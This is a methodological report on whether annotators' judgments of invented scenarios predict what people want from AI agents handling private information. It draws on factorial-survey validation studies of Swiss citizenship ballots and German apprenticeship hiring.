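# Human judgments of fictional scenarios as training data for AI agents' norms: how valid are they?

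## What a scenario judgment is and what it would have to predict

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person, such as reading their files, sending messages, filling in forms and making purchases. To be acceptable, its actions must stay within what people allow, including which details it puts in an email and what it buys without asking. Developers can train the model to do this by writing short descriptions of invented situations, paying people to judge them, and using the judgments as training data. Whether those judgments match what the same people would want from an agent working for them is an open empirical question. Survey researchers studied a version of this question long before such agents existed.

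In one invented item, Dana asks her agent to email her colleague Martin, tell him she can't make Thursday's project review, and suggest another day. The agent checks her calendar for a free slot and sees "oncology follow-up, 2 pm" on Thursday. It drafts a polite message that gives the follow-up as the reason. An annotator, a person paid to label examples for training or testing a model, reads this in one paragraph and has to say whether mentioning the follow-up is acceptable. The annotator has never met Dana or Martin, and no email goes out whatever the answer.

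### The factorial survey

Researchers call a short description like this a vignette. Ratings of a single vignette don't show why people object. If most annotators object to Dana's email, they may be objecting to the word "oncology", to Martin as the recipient, or to an agent that volunteers anything. A factorial survey can separate these reasons. The researcher chooses the features that might matter (the attributes) and a few values for each, combines the values at random into many vignettes, collects ratings, and uses regression to estimate how much each attribute affects the rating. Auspurg, Hinz and Liebig (2009), in *Complexity, Learning Effects and Plausibility of Vignettes in the Factorial Survey Design*, write that the method can isolate single factors that often occur together in reality. In a real office, people mostly confide medical news to colleagues they are close to, so watching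 them would not show whether closeness or the news itself makes the difference.

Suppose the researcher varies two attributes of Dana's email. The recipient is either a close colleague or a client, and the stated reason is either "a medical appointment" or "an oncology follow-up". That makes four vignettes. A hundred annotators judge each one, and these (invented) percentages call the message acceptable:

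| | "a medical appointment" | "an oncology follow-up" |
|---|---|---|
| Close colleague | 96 | 60 |
| Client | 92 | 48 |

Averaged over the two wordings, approval falls from 78% for the colleague to 70% for the client, an attribute effect of −8 points. Averaged over the two recipients, it falls from 94% to 54% when the message names the oncology follow-up, an effect of −40. A linear regression on the same answers gives

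approval = 98 − 8 × client − 40 × oncology

where "client" and "oncology" equal 1 if the vignette has that feature and 0 if it does not. The equation predicts 98, 90, 58 and 50, each within two points of the real figure. The small misses have a pattern: switching to a client costs 4 points when the reason is vague and 12 when it is specific. A researcher who cares about that adds a term for the combination. The average over all four vignettes, 74%, is the level of approval.

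The sociologist Peter Rossi pioneered the method. In a talk at NYU Shanghai, Guillermina Jasso, who developed much of its later statistics, traced the idea to Paul Lazarsfeld's comments on Rossi's dissertation, about showing respondents descriptions of fictitious families. Jasso describes the aim as recovering the "equations-inside-the-head" that people use to reach a judgment, and the regression above is a simplified example of one. Nearly all the early applications studied judgments. The chapters of *Measuring social judgements* (Rossi and Nock, 1982) cover the social standing of households, family prestige, child abuse and distributive justice. *Factorial Survey Methods for Studying Beliefs and Judgments* (Jasso, 2006) built the statistical framework around two kinds of answer, beliefs about how things are and judgments about how they ought to be.

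Petzold and Wolbring (2019) note in *What Can We Learn From Factorial Surveys About Human Behavior?* that Rossi proposed the factorial survey for studying attitudes and normative judgments, but that researchers now increasingly use it to study what people intend to do, for instance in hiring, moving house for a partner's job, or bribing university staff. Most studies that check vignettes against reality belong to this later use, so they test something a little different from the normative judgment itself, which a developer of agents may want.

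### Contextual integrity and why it suits vignettes

For questions about sharing information, most of this research takes its attributes from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. The theory defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information rather than secrecy. A flow is appropriate when it fits the norms of its social context, and five parameters describe it: the sender, the recipient, the subject (whom the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the conditions under which the information passes). In *Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) give the example of a patient sharing their own medical data with a doctor for a check-up. They add that leaving any of the five parameters unstated makes the analysis inconclusive.

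In Dana's case, the agent is the sender, acting on her behalf. Martin is the recipient, Dana is the subject, and the type of information is a health condition. The transmission principle is harder to identify because Dana asked for a rescheduling email but didn't say whether to give a reason.

Five parameters with interchangeable values are close to a factorial survey. *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (2018) used them this way for household devices, averaging acceptability scores over pairs of parameters to see which combinations people rejected. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023) applied the approach to language models, using 98 vignettes from an older survey template that Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum had written for human respondents. *PrivacyLens* (2024), a test of how agents handle private information, also builds its scenarios from the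 five parameters. In one scenario, a doctor knows a baby's sex from an ultrasound before the mother does. Changing any one element of such a case may change the expected norm.

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 300 American ChatGPT users about companies and institutions receiving their chat histories. The study varied seven attributes, including the recipient, the purpose, the kind of conversation and whether the user had consented, which gave 10,080 possible vignettes. Each respondent rated the appropriateness of a random 30 on a scale from 0 to 100, for a total of 9,000 judgments. Not telling the user about the collection lowered the rating by 4.15 points compared with asking for consent in advance. The recipient, the purpose and the country had no detectable effect. For example, ratings for a hospital were not detectably higher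 than those for an insurance company.

This result is odd for a theory in which recipients matter so much. Tran and colleagues suggest that respondents may see sharing chat data as a problem no matter who receives it, or that the distinctions people care about differ from those the survey offered. Fatigue could also explain the result, since thirty near-identical paragraphs are a lot to read carefully and the median respondent finished the entire five-part survey in seventeen and a half minutes. The ratings alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right, which illustrates why an outside check is useful.

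Vignettes also handle trade-offs poorly. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), a study of how many wrongly flagged travellers the public would tolerate, criticises the conventional format for this and adds that a five-point answer scale is too coarse to separate neighbouring values. Dana's email also involves a trade-off, since by giving the reason she gives up some privacy but makes it more likely that Martin will move the meeting without fuss.

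### From judgments to a training signal

Developers often collect the judgments as comparisons, in which annotators see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. The developers then train a reward model, a second model that scores responses, to reproduce the annotators' picks. During training, the agent produces many responses, and an algorithm adjusts it towards the ones that score well. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to agents that handle private information. Annotators read a story, a user's instruction and two candidate messages, marked whether each message leaked something sensitive or left out something the task required, chose between the messages, and explained the choice. In one version of the training, a language model uses those annotations to score each new message for the same scenario. No human checks the new message at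 that stage, so errors in the labels can affect what the agent does.

### From the annotator to the principal

Dana is the principal, the person for whom the agent acts, and she has to live with the result. She cannot take the information back once Martin knows about her illness, whereas the annotator is paid the same for either answer. She also knows things that the written scenario leaves out, such as whether Martin drove her to the first appointment or whether he gossips. An annotator without such facts has to imagine them or answer for an average colleague.

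The annotator can also know more than Dana does. A question about the oncology entry draws the annotator's attention to it, while Dana, who delegated the email so as not to think about it, may never see the draft. Either of them may also lack information that the agent had. The annotators in the study by Tamber and colleagues, for example, did not have the agent's long record of tool calls or its stored memories of the user.

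The time spent on the judgment also differs. An annotator considers the item for a few minutes, in a queue of similar ones. Dana might think about the situation for two seconds between meetings, or for several weeks if Martin tells the whole department.

The last difference is that an agent acts for the person. An annotator who reads that a message mentions a medical appointment may picture Dana typing the words herself, which would be a decision to confide in Martin. The agent made no such decision on her behalf; it found the words in a calendar. People might therefore hold an agent to a stricter standard than they hold themselves, or to a more lenient one if they think a tool that follows instructions isn't betraying anyone. Both guesses are plausible, and only data from delegated situations, in which an agent really acts and the person may not see each step, could decide between them.

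### Three things a judgment might predict

Whether scenario judgments are valid depends on what they should predict. In this report, they are valid for a given target if they predict it in the delegated situation accurately enough for the decision the agent has to make. Agreement among annotators does not establish this. A hundred people can agree that Dana's email is fine even if their judgments poorly predict what they would want from their own agents.

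One possible target is the norm, the shared standard of what is appropriate. Opp, in *Norms and Interests*, defines norms by their "oughtness", meaning that they state what should or should not be the case. He distinguishes them from interests, meaning all other motives. The two can conflict, as when a person thinks citizens ought to protest but also wants to avoid repression. Jasso and Opp (1997), in *Probing the Character of Norms*, used a factorial survey of Leipzig residents in 1993 to measure four aspects of norms about political action: whether a norm requires an act, forbids it, or does either depending on circumstances; whether it holds unconditionally; how strongly people subscribe to it; and how widely they share it. More than two thirds of the norms they measured required an act in some circumstances and forbade it in others, and individuals disagreed about the content. If norms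 about disclosure are similar, a flat rule such as "never mention health" will misstate most of them, and one annotator's answer will capture only part of a norm.

Another target is a person's preference, meaning what they want in their own case. Dana may be glad for everyone to know about her cancer and still agree that assistants in general should keep quiet about such things. The last target is behaviour, meaning what she does when the draft appears on her screen. She may press "send" without reading it, and researchers dispute whether such behaviour reveals anything about norms.

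The wording of the question determines what an annotator is judging. *Privacy as a Planned Behavior* (2021) built 48 disclosure situations from three types of information, four kinds of recipient and four sources of the suggestion to disclose. For each situation, it separately measured the respondent's own attitude, the "subjective norm" (roughly, what the respondent thinks others expect) and how much control the respondent felt. A dataset with a single "acceptable?" button merges at least the attitude and the norm.

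Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reviewed nine works that apply contextual integrity to language models and concluded that every one substituted either legal rules or crowdsourced preferences for privacy norms. They give the example of the American requirement that physicians report certain diseases. Patients may find the report inappropriate because it breaks confidentiality, yet it serves public health. They treat survey answers as a starting point, after which someone still has to ask who gains and loses from a flow of information and whether the flow serves the aims of its context.

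The objection is right that calling an average of ratings a norm does not make it one. It does not settle whether the ratings predict what principals want, which may be the more pressing question for much of an agent's work. The difference between a norm and a principal's preference matters most when third parties are involved. If the calendar entry concerned Dana's sister, the disclosure would not become appropriate just because Dana was relaxed about it.

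### What to check the judgments against

A validation study needs a benchmark of real decisions or judgments to compare with the vignette answers. Real choices are the obvious candidate because people live with the consequences, but they can rest on mistakes. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared two ways for experimental subjects to convey their preferences to an AI agent: describing them, or making choices from which the agent could learn. About three quarters of the subjects did at least as well by choosing. But when subjects had to pick one of the two agents to decide for them, and one was more accurate, only 56% picked it, a share statistically indistinguishable from chance. Most had picked the agent they expected to do at least as well, but their expectations were often wrong. Choices to delegate may be especially prone to such mistakes, since people have little experience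 of how the agent performs.

Judgments made in the moment are another candidate. The agent shows Dana its draft and asks her about it. She now has her own stakes and knows Martin, and the agent can ask what is appropriate as well as what she will do. She is also busy, and the interruption may affect her answer.

A researcher can instead ask her afterwards, when she has seen how Martin reacted. That judgment draws on the most information, but it reflects luck as well as the quality of the decision, because a careless disclosure to a discreet colleague ends well. It also covers only the disclosures she found out about.

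Some researchers look to established practice instead of asking hypothetical questions. *Understanding Privacy Norms through Web Forms* (2024) infers norms from the personal information that popular websites request, but this treats what organisations collect as evidence of what people accept.

### Errors in the level and errors in the effects

Vignette answers can differ from a benchmark in two ways that call for different remedies, and an experiment by Petzold and Wolbring separates them. They randomly divided 280 students at the University of Mannheim into two equal groups. One group received an apparently misdirected email telling a stranger that he had won a scholarship and had to confirm it within a month. The other group saw a picture of such an email in a survey and said how likely they would be to alert the sender. In the survey, 66.5% said they would definitely do so, but only 37.9%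 of the students who received the email did.

The vignette responses were badly off on the overall level of helping but much closer on the effects of the attributes. The study varied the size of the scholarship (€897 a month or €100) and the winner's name (German or Arabic). In both groups, the larger sum made people more willing to help, and the name made no detectable difference. Because the two groups answered on different scales and the samples were small, the comparison is better evidence about the direction of the effects than about their size. Alerting the sender also took almost no effort, and Petzold and Wolbring expect vignettes to predict behavior less well when the respectable answer is easy to give but hard to act on.

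A sociologist who wants to know whether money or ethnicity affects helping needs only the effects, and can tolerate an inflated level. An agent needs an accurate level too, because it has to decide whether to go ahead or stop and ask. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 uses of agents. Respondents often favoured letting the AI do much of the work while a human kept some involvement, oversight or the final say. An agent built to follow that preference must know when to check with its principal.

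Suppose a question does Dana harm *c*, an unwanted disclosure does her harm *h*, and the probability that she would accept the message is *p*. Sending the message has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *h*. Asking first has a harm of *c*, assuming she always gives the right answer. The agent should send the message without asking only when *p* is greater than 1 − *c*/*h*. If an unwanted disclosure is ten times as harmful as a question, the threshold is 90%.

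The next table shows the agent's estimate of *p*, using the invented percentages from the worked example, alongside two ways real principals might differ from the annotators.

| Message | Annotators | Principals: lower level | Principals: different effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague, "medical appointment" | 96 | 86 | 96 |
| Client, "medical appointment" | 92 | 82 | 60 |
| Colleague, "oncology follow-up" | 60 | 50 | 92 |
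| Client, "oncology follow-up" | 48 | 38 | 48 |

An agent that relies on the annotators sends both "medical appointment" messages without asking and checks with Dana about the others. If principals are ten points less approving in every case, every attribute effect in the training data is still correct, but the agent should have asked in all four cases. In the last column, the overall approval level is correct, at 74%, but principals care mainly about who receives the message and little about how specific it is. The agent then asks as often as it should, but half its questions are about messages to colleagues that principals would happily send, and it writes to clients without asking when 40% of principals object.

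A uniform error in the level is easier to correct than wrong attribute effects. A developer with a modest sample of real decisions can estimate the gap and shift every prediction by that amount. Correcting attribute effects requires new evidence on each attribute, and a developer who has only scenario judgments cannot tell that the effects are wrong.

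## Swiss citizenship votes: survey answers checked against secret ballots

Until 2003, citizens in some Swiss municipalities voted on whether individual foreign residents should receive citizenship. Two to six weeks before the vote, they received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant, typically covering sex, age, country of origin, education, years in Switzerland, command of German, and how well local officials thought the person had integrated. Citizens voted yes or no on each applicant by secret ballot, and applicants with a majority of yes votes became Swiss citizens. The procedure resembles a factorial survey, except that the votes decided real applications.

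*Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* (Hainmueller and Hangartner, 2013) uses the leaflets and vote counts for 2,429 applications in 44 municipalities between 1970 and 2003. Country of origin mattered far more than any other characteristic. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia drew 13 to 15 percentage points more "no" votes than otherwise similar applicants from richer northern and western European countries. Speaking excellent rather than sufficient German made no detectable difference.

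### Why the ballots make a good benchmark

Researchers who observe a real choice rarely know what information the person had. An employer may have rejected a candidate because of their degree, or because of an interview remark that no dataset records. Most Swiss voters had only the leaflet, which the researchers also had. The researchers could therefore run the same kind of regression on the votes as on the survey answers and compare the results for each attribute.

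Some voters did know more, because they were friends with an applicant or had heard gossip. Gossip should reach a larger share of voters in small towns, so if it explained the origin penalty, the penalty should differ between small and large municipalities. Hainmueller and Hangartner found little difference. Applicants from the former Yugoslavia drew 15.6 points more "no" votes in municipalities with over 5,000 voters and 13.4 points more in smaller ones.

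Voters also had little reason to make themselves look good, since the ballot was secret and nobody had to explain a vote. The lack of explanations was the main reason the Swiss Federal Court ruled the procedure unconstitutional in July 2003. Rejected applicants had a right to appeal and therefore to a justification, which a secret ballot cannot provide.

### Five ways to present the same applicant

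*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) reports a 2014 survey in which respondents decided on invented applicants. The descriptions used the seven attributes listed above, in the same order as the original leaflets. The researchers knew of no earlier study that had checked vignettes against real behaviour. A few marketing and transport studies had compared market shares predicted from surveys with actual market shares, but such a prediction can be right even if the survey is wrong about why people buy.

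Each respondent completed ten screens in one of five formats, assigned at random:

- **Single vignette:** one applicant, described in a short paragraph, whom the respondent accepts or rejects.
- **Paired vignette:** two such paragraphs, one below the other, with a separate decision on each applicant.
- **Single conjoint:** one applicant, shown in a table that resembles a CV. Survey researchers call this tabular format a conjoint design.
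- **Paired conjoint:** two applicants side by side in the table, with a separate decision on each.
- **Forced-choice paired conjoint:** the same table, but the respondent has to pick one of the two applicants.

The single vignette is closest to what voters saw, and the forced choice is furthest from it because voters could accept or reject as many applicants as they liked.

The researchers drew 1,979 Swiss citizens at random from the municipalities that had held such votes, recruited them by telephone and surveyed them online. They limited the analysis to people aged 30 or older who said they had taken part in naturalisation referendums. About 34% of that age group said so, which leaves at most about 670 people, or roughly 130 per format. A follow-up experiment used the forced-choice format with students and staff at a large university in Zurich.

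### Which formats matched the votes

The survey and the votes each yield 21 attribute effects. Each effect compares one value of an attribute with a reference value, for example Turkey with the Netherlands. The "error" in the next table is the absolute difference, in percentage points, between the effect in the survey and the effect in the votes.

| Format | Mean error | Largest error | Correlation with benchmark predictions | Respondents who accepted everyone |
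|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired conjoint | 2 | 9 | 0.75 | 56% |
| Paired conjoint, forced choice | 4 | 21 | 0.58 | not possible |
| Paired vignette | 3 | 15 | 0.49 | 63% |
| Single conjoint | 5 | 19 | 0.49 | 70% |
| Single vignette | 4 | 17 | 0.44 | 72% |
| Forced choice, university sample | 7 | 28 | 0.23 | not possible |

The paired conjoint came closest to the votes. In the votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia faced a penalty of 15 to 19 points compared with Dutch applicants, and the paired conjoint reproduced this penalty almost exactly. It also found only small effects for most of the attributes that had mattered little to voters.

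The mean errors make the weaker formats look better than they were, because most of the true effects are close to zero. Four of the 21 effects are the large penalties for origin (Turkey, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and the rest of the former Yugoslavia). A survey that found no effects would miss each of those four by 15 to 19 points, but these misses would add only about 3 points to its mean error across all 21 effects. The single vignette had a mean error of 4, so it did little better than such a survey, if at all.

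The formats differed more clearly in their correlations with the benchmark. For every real applicant, the researchers predicted the chance of a "no" vote once from the attribute effects in the survey and once from those in the votes, then correlated the two sets of predictions. The correlation was 0.75 for the paired conjoint and 0.44 for the single vignette. In the main sample, nine of the single vignette's 21 effects differed significantly from the benchmark, more than for any other format. None of its origin effects was statistically distinguishable from zero, so a researcher relying on it could have concluded that Swiss voters ignored nationality. The forced choice did worse on one attribute, as its estimate of the advantage of being born in Switzerland was off by 21 points.

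Resemblance to the real task therefore predicted accuracy poorly. The same may be true of scenarios for AI agents. A developer might closely reproduce the look of an email client and still collect less accurate judgments than a plain table with two versions of Dana's message would give.

### The university sample

The students and staff in Zurich answered very differently from the main sample, although their survey used one of the same formats. They penalised German applicants by 10 points and Austrian applicants by 8 compared with Dutch ones, but did not penalise applicants from Turkey or the former Yugoslavia. Hainmueller and colleagues conclude that a survey sample has to match the target population as closely as possible.

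The university sample's answers poorly predicted how a different group of people had voted. This does not show that the respondents were dishonest or careless, since they might have voted exactly as they answered in a referendum of their own. Hainmueller and colleagues contrast this result with earlier findings that convenience samples, such as workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, replicate the results of representative samples. Those findings came from comparing surveys with other surveys, which cannot reveal an error that both share.

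Annotators are a convenience sample too. If people with a serious illness feel differently about disclosing it than the annotators do, a better-designed item will only measure the annotators' view more precisely. The developer has to recruit some of the people the agent will act for.

### Why pairs may work better

Hainmueller and colleagues suggest that seeing two applicants at once made respondents engage more with the task. In this survey, the easiest way to satisfice, or answer with the least effort that seems acceptable, was to accept every applicant. The share of respondents who did so ranged from 56% in the paired conjoint to 72% in the single vignette.

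Such answers reduce every attribute effect. If a share *s* of respondents accept everyone, and an attribute has an effect *e* among the rest, then

observed effect = (1 − *s*) × *e*

Suppose that respondents who distinguish between applicants reject 20% of the Dutch and 60% of the Turkish ones, an effect of 40 percentage points. If 56% of the sample accept everyone, the overall rejection rates are 8.8% and 26.4%, and the effect is 17.6 points. If 72% accept everyone but nobody's view of Turkish applicants changes, the rates fall to 5.6% and 16.8%, and the effect falls to 11.2 points.

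Survey respondents who accept every applicant may mean it. Some real voters presumably also voted yes on every applicant, which reduced the effects in the benchmark in the same way. The survey is wrong only to the extent that blanket acceptance is more common among its respondents than among voters.

The evidence for engagement is also weaker than it looks. Respondents with paired formats had twice as many chances to reject somebody, because they judged 20 applicants and the others judged ten. A person who rejects one applicant in twenty at random will accept all of ten applicants 60% of the time, but all of twenty only 36% of the time. This could explain some of the fall in blanket acceptance. The researchers also cite the longer time that respondents with paired formats spent deciding as a sign of engagement. These respondents spent about 60% more time in total, but about 20% less on each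 applicant.

Blanket acceptance cannot explain the whole difference between formats either. The share of respondents who rejected anyone was 44% in the paired conjoint and 30% in the single conjoint, so by the formula a 15-point penalty should fall to about 10, but the penalty for Croatian applicants disappeared completely in the single conjoint. Perhaps comparing two applicants makes people notice differences they would otherwise miss. The study could not test this, and the groups were small, so the result may be partly due to chance.

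Random error also shrinks effects, even among people who pay attention. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) repeated eight published conjoint studies and showed respondents the same pair of profiles twice, a few moments apart. On average, respondents picked the same profile 77% of the time. The researchers had already dropped people who failed an attention check, and they found little evidence that inattention explained the inconsistent answers.

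Their correction assumes that each answer has a probability *τ* of being the opposite of what the person prefers. Two answers to the same question agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *τ*)² + *τ*². Agreement of 75% implies that *τ* is about 0.15. The observed effect is the true effect multiplied by 1 − 2*τ*, which is 0.7 here, so a true effect of 20 points appears as 14, and dividing by 0.7 recovers the 20. A developer could estimate *τ* by repeating one item for each annotator. Voters can also make mistakes on a ballot, though, so correcting only the survey might make it match the votes less well.

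### Too few rejections

None of the formats correctly predicted the level of opposition. For the real applicants, the paired conjoint predicted that about 21% of decisions would be rejections, compared with 37% in the referendums. The other formats came no closer, except the forced choice, which fixes the rate at 50%. The 37% corresponds to the average share of "no" votes in the data collected by Hainmueller and Hangartner, although Hainmueller and colleagues call it a rejection rate. Only 24% of the applications failed, because an applicant needed a bare majority. The share of "no" votes is the right comparison for individual answers, so the gap is about 16 points.

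Too many respondents accepting every applicant would produce a gap in this direction. If 56% of respondents accepted everyone and the overall rejection rate was 21%, the remaining 44% rejected about 48% of applicants. Dropping the respondents who accepted everyone would therefore overshoot the 37%, as expected if some of them were sincere.

A similar error in training data could lead an agent to act when it should ask first. In the earlier case, the agent may send a message without asking only if at least 90% of principals would approve. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators tick "acceptable" on every item without reading, while the other 40 read carefully and 32 of them approve. The recorded approval is 92%, so the agent sends the message. It should have asked, because approval among the annotators who read the item is only 80%.

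Random error has the opposite effect when approval is high, because it pulls every percentage towards 50. With *τ* at 0.15, a true approval of 96% appears as 82%, and the agent interrupts Dana over a message that nearly everyone would accept. A developer who sees only the average approval cannot tell which of the two errors distorted it. Repeated items help measure random error, and items that any attentive reader would reject help detect blanket approval.

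### How far the result carries

The survey took place more than ten years after the last referendums. That gap should have made its results less likely to match the votes, although other polls suggest that attitudes to immigration in these municipalities stayed fairly stable. Respondents could also have hidden a bias against Turkish applicants because the subject was sensitive. They evidently did not do so in the paired conjoint, perhaps because seven attributes varied at once, so a rejection did not have to seem based on nationality.

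Other features made the test easier to pass. The respondents in the analysis had already taken part in such votes, whereas few annotators have had an agent write to a colleague about their health. The real voters also judged strangers on paper, so the survey removed the consequences but kept nearly everything else. A scenario about Dana's agent removes the consequences and also replaces a colleague she knows with a name in a paragraph. The consequences of the real votes fell mostly on other people, whereas a bad disclosure would harm Dana herself. A single ballot also rarely decided anything, since municipalities had an average of about 4,000 registered voters.

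The short list of attributes may be the most important reason for the Swiss match. Fu and Li (2024), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, argue that a main reason is that respondents and voters considered almost the same attributes. They model a decision as a weighted sum of attributes, with weights that add up to 1. When a survey shows fewer attributes than people consider in real life, those shown get more weight and their effects grow. If Dana would weigh five things equally, each has a weight of 0.2. An annotator who sees only two of them, and does not imagine the rest, gives each a weight of 0.5, which exaggerates its effect 2.5 times. Fu and Li add that an attribute that stands out can also change the ranking of the others or reverse the direction of an effect. They cite a study by Boas, Hidalgo and Melo in which voters punished corruption in a survey but did not act on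 the same information about their own mayor.

Decisions about agents seldom come with a leaflet containing all the relevant information. Researchers have nevertheless cited the Swiss result to support role-played labels for agents that make purchases. However, Möller and Petzold report in *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?* that findings vary widely across studies comparing vignettes with observed behaviour.

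The benchmark also measures behaviour, which here conflicted with the norm that most people professed. In a 2008 poll that Hainmueller and Hangartner cite, 88% of Swiss voters agreed that naturalisation decisions should be free of discrimination by origin, and the constitution forbids such discrimination. A model trained on the paired conjoint answers would learn to reject Turkish applicants more often than Dutch ones. It would predict votes well but contradict what the same public called appropriate. The single vignette showed no detectable origin effect, so it agrees better with the professed norm, but possibly only because inattentive answers hide every effect, including those that a norm would support.

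Finally, secret ballots cannot be traced to individuals, so the study compares averages from different groups of people. Respondents may have misjudged their own behaviour in ways that cancelled out in those averages. Such errors matter little for explaining a referendum, but they matter for an agent that has to predict what its own principal wants. Checking individual predictions requires survey answers and real decisions from the same people or organisations. A study of German employers obtained both for hiring.

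## German employers: the same firms surveyed and observed

Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 fictitious applications to German companies that were advertising apprenticeships, one to each company, and recorded which applicants were invited. Eight weeks later they wrote to the same email addresses and asked the employers to judge very similar applicants in an online survey, which 480 employers completed. The survey is closer to its benchmark than the Swiss study's was, because every respondent came from a company that had recently handled a similar application.

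### One application, then eight profiles

The positions were in electronics, laboratory work, administration and media. All the fictitious applicants had middling grades and the Abitur, the school certificate that qualifies Germans for university. Among other attributes, the researchers randomly varied whether the applicant's name was German (such as Julia Fischer) or Turkish (such as Zeynep Yilmaz), and whether the applicant had spent some time at college and left without a degree. They counted an invitation to an interview or an assessment test as a success, and a rejection or no reply as a failure.

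For the survey, the researchers told employers that the applicants were fictitious but disguised the purpose of the study. To make the profiles realistic, they gave each one a short cover letter, a CV and an abbreviated school certificate, all on one screen, whereas most factorial surveys offer a paragraph of text. Each employer rated eight profiles one at a time, then saw all eight together and decided whom to invite. Recruiters had said in interviews before the study that they worked in this order. Of the respondents, 94% said they chose apprentices themselves, alone or with colleagues.

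Forster and Neugebauer predicted, in a preregistered plan, that the survey would reproduce the effect of an applicant's education better than the effect of a Turkish name. Employers can legitimately prefer one educational path to another, but rejecting someone for a Turkish name is illegal, so respondents might hide it.

### A similar invitation rate, but different effects

| | Real applications | Survey |
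|---|---|---|
| Average invitation rate | 54% | 59% |
| Effect of a Turkish name | −7.0 points | −0.1 points |
| Effect of some college without a degree | +2.8 points (not significant) | −5.0 points |

The penalty for a Turkish name disappeared in the survey. The survey estimate has a standard error of 1.1 points, so a penalty of more than two or three points there is unlikely. Contrary to the prediction, the survey matched real invitations no better on education. Having left college had no detectable effect on real invitations (the estimate was slightly positive), but employers in the survey invited these applicants significantly less often. The two experiments differ by about eight points on this attribute, slightly more than on the name.

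The overall survey and field rates are much closer than in the experiment with misdirected emails. This may be partly luck, because the applicant pools differed. A quarter of the survey profiles had only an intermediate school certificate, which lowered their chances by 12 points compared with the Abitur. All the fictitious applicants in the field had more schooling than that. Without those profiles, the survey rate would be roughly 61%. Employers in the survey also always chose among eight applicants, whereas the number of applicants for a real position varies.

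An agent that screened applicants using these survey answers would therefore invite about as many people as the firms did, but not the same people. A developer would see little sign of this problem by checking only the invitation rate.

The study compares averages. Each company received only one application, so nobody can tell whether a particular company would have treated the other name differently. The field results in the table cover all 3,002 companies, 84% of which did not complete the survey. Companies that discriminate may be less willing to answer questions about hiring. Forster and Neugebauer found that the two samples were similar in location and firm size, and that limiting the field data to companies that had completed the survey brought the field results no closer to the survey results. This last check is weak, because with 480 applications and an invitation rate near 50%, the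 standard error of the name effect is about 4.5 points. A real penalty of seven points would often go undetected.

### Filtering for honesty and effort

Keeping only honest and careful respondents might improve survey data. Forster and Neugebauer tested this using three measures. They measured the tendency to give flattering answers with six statements such as "In an argument, I always remain factual and objective", assuming that people who agree strongly are presenting themselves too favorably. They also recorded the time spent on each profile and asked about attitudes to surveys, including how hard respondents usually try to answer correctly. For each measure, they divided the employers into three groups and estimated the effects separately for each group.

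None of the nine groups reproduced the penalty for Turkish names, and the same analyses for education led to the same conclusion. Each group had 117 to 215 employers making eight decisions each, so the standard error should be around two points, and a seven-point penalty would probably have shown up.

The filters were fairly crude. Both questionnaires had a reliability of about 0.65, so roughly a third of the variation in scores was noise. Someone who slants their answers about applicants may also slant their answers about themselves. The time filter compared employers who spent less than 24.5 seconds per profile with those who spent more than 33, so it cannot show what effect five minutes of thought would have.

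Filtering for honesty also cannot help if respondents don't know how they would act. *Unequal?* (Krogh 2023) gives some reason to think this happens in hiring. Krogh sent pairs of applications to 600 Danish vacancies, one of each pair from a wheelchair user, and then interviewed 34 employers who had invited at least one of the two applicants. Some called their rejection of the wheelchair user a coincidence, some struggled to explain it, and some wondered whether they had an unconscious bias. Employers like these could answer a survey sincerely and still mispredict what they would do. Companies that collect annotations can discard answers from workers who rush or contradict themselves, but this kind of error would remain in the data.

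### The dispute over the comparison

Pickett (2025), in *Invalidating Factorial Survey Experiments Using Invalid Comparisons Is Bad Practice*, argues that the two experiments were too different for a meaningful comparison. The most substantial objection is that grades and family background were the same for all applicants in the field experiment but ranged from low to high in the survey, which also added the intermediate certificate. Earlier research on survey design has found that respondents give an attribute more weight when it takes more values or covers a wider range, which can leave less weight for the other attributes. By Pickett's count, only 310 of the 3,840 survey profiles (8%) matched the field applications on grades, family background and education, and employers saw 272 of these after seeing profiles that did not match.

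Forster and Neugebauer (2025) concede in their reply, *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments*, that this argument has "some validity". They answer that the fictitious applicants in the field also competed with real applicants of varying ability, whom researchers cannot control, and say they added the weaker profiles to imitate that competition.

This is a good answer for the name, because recruiters who opened a real application from Zeynep Yilmaz were presumably also comparing it with stronger and weaker ones, and the penalty still appeared. It is a weaker answer for education. Half of the survey profiles described people who had left college, so a typical employer saw about four of them among eight consecutive profiles. That could easily turn leaving college into a criterion, when in a real pile of applications it might be a detail in one CV. Analysing only the first profile each employer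 saw did not bring the survey results closer to the field results, but that again leaves only 480 decisions.

Pickett also objects to the names and photographs. The field experiment used one name for each combination of sex and origin, so if employers disliked the name Mehmet Yilmaz for a reason other than its origin, the result would look like ethnic discrimination. The survey used a larger set of names. Forster and Neugebauer show that controlling for first names leaves the survey estimate at −0.1 points, although its standard error doubles to 2.4. This check doesn't test the four names used in the field, but earlier field research in Germany had found a penalty of similar size, so a quirk of those names is an unlikely explanation. The photographs did affect invitations in the survey, but the researchers used the same photographs with German and Turkish names, so differences between the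 pictures could not by themselves create or hide a name penalty.

Other differences between the field applications and the survey profiles were hard to avoid. The field applications included full certificates, the names of real schools, and an explanation of why the applicant wanted to move back to their hometown. The researchers needed that explanation because they applied all over Germany but could receive post at only one address, in Siegen. They left it out of the survey because repeating it in eight consecutive profiles would have looked strange. There is no obvious reason why leaving it out would remove an ethnic penalty.

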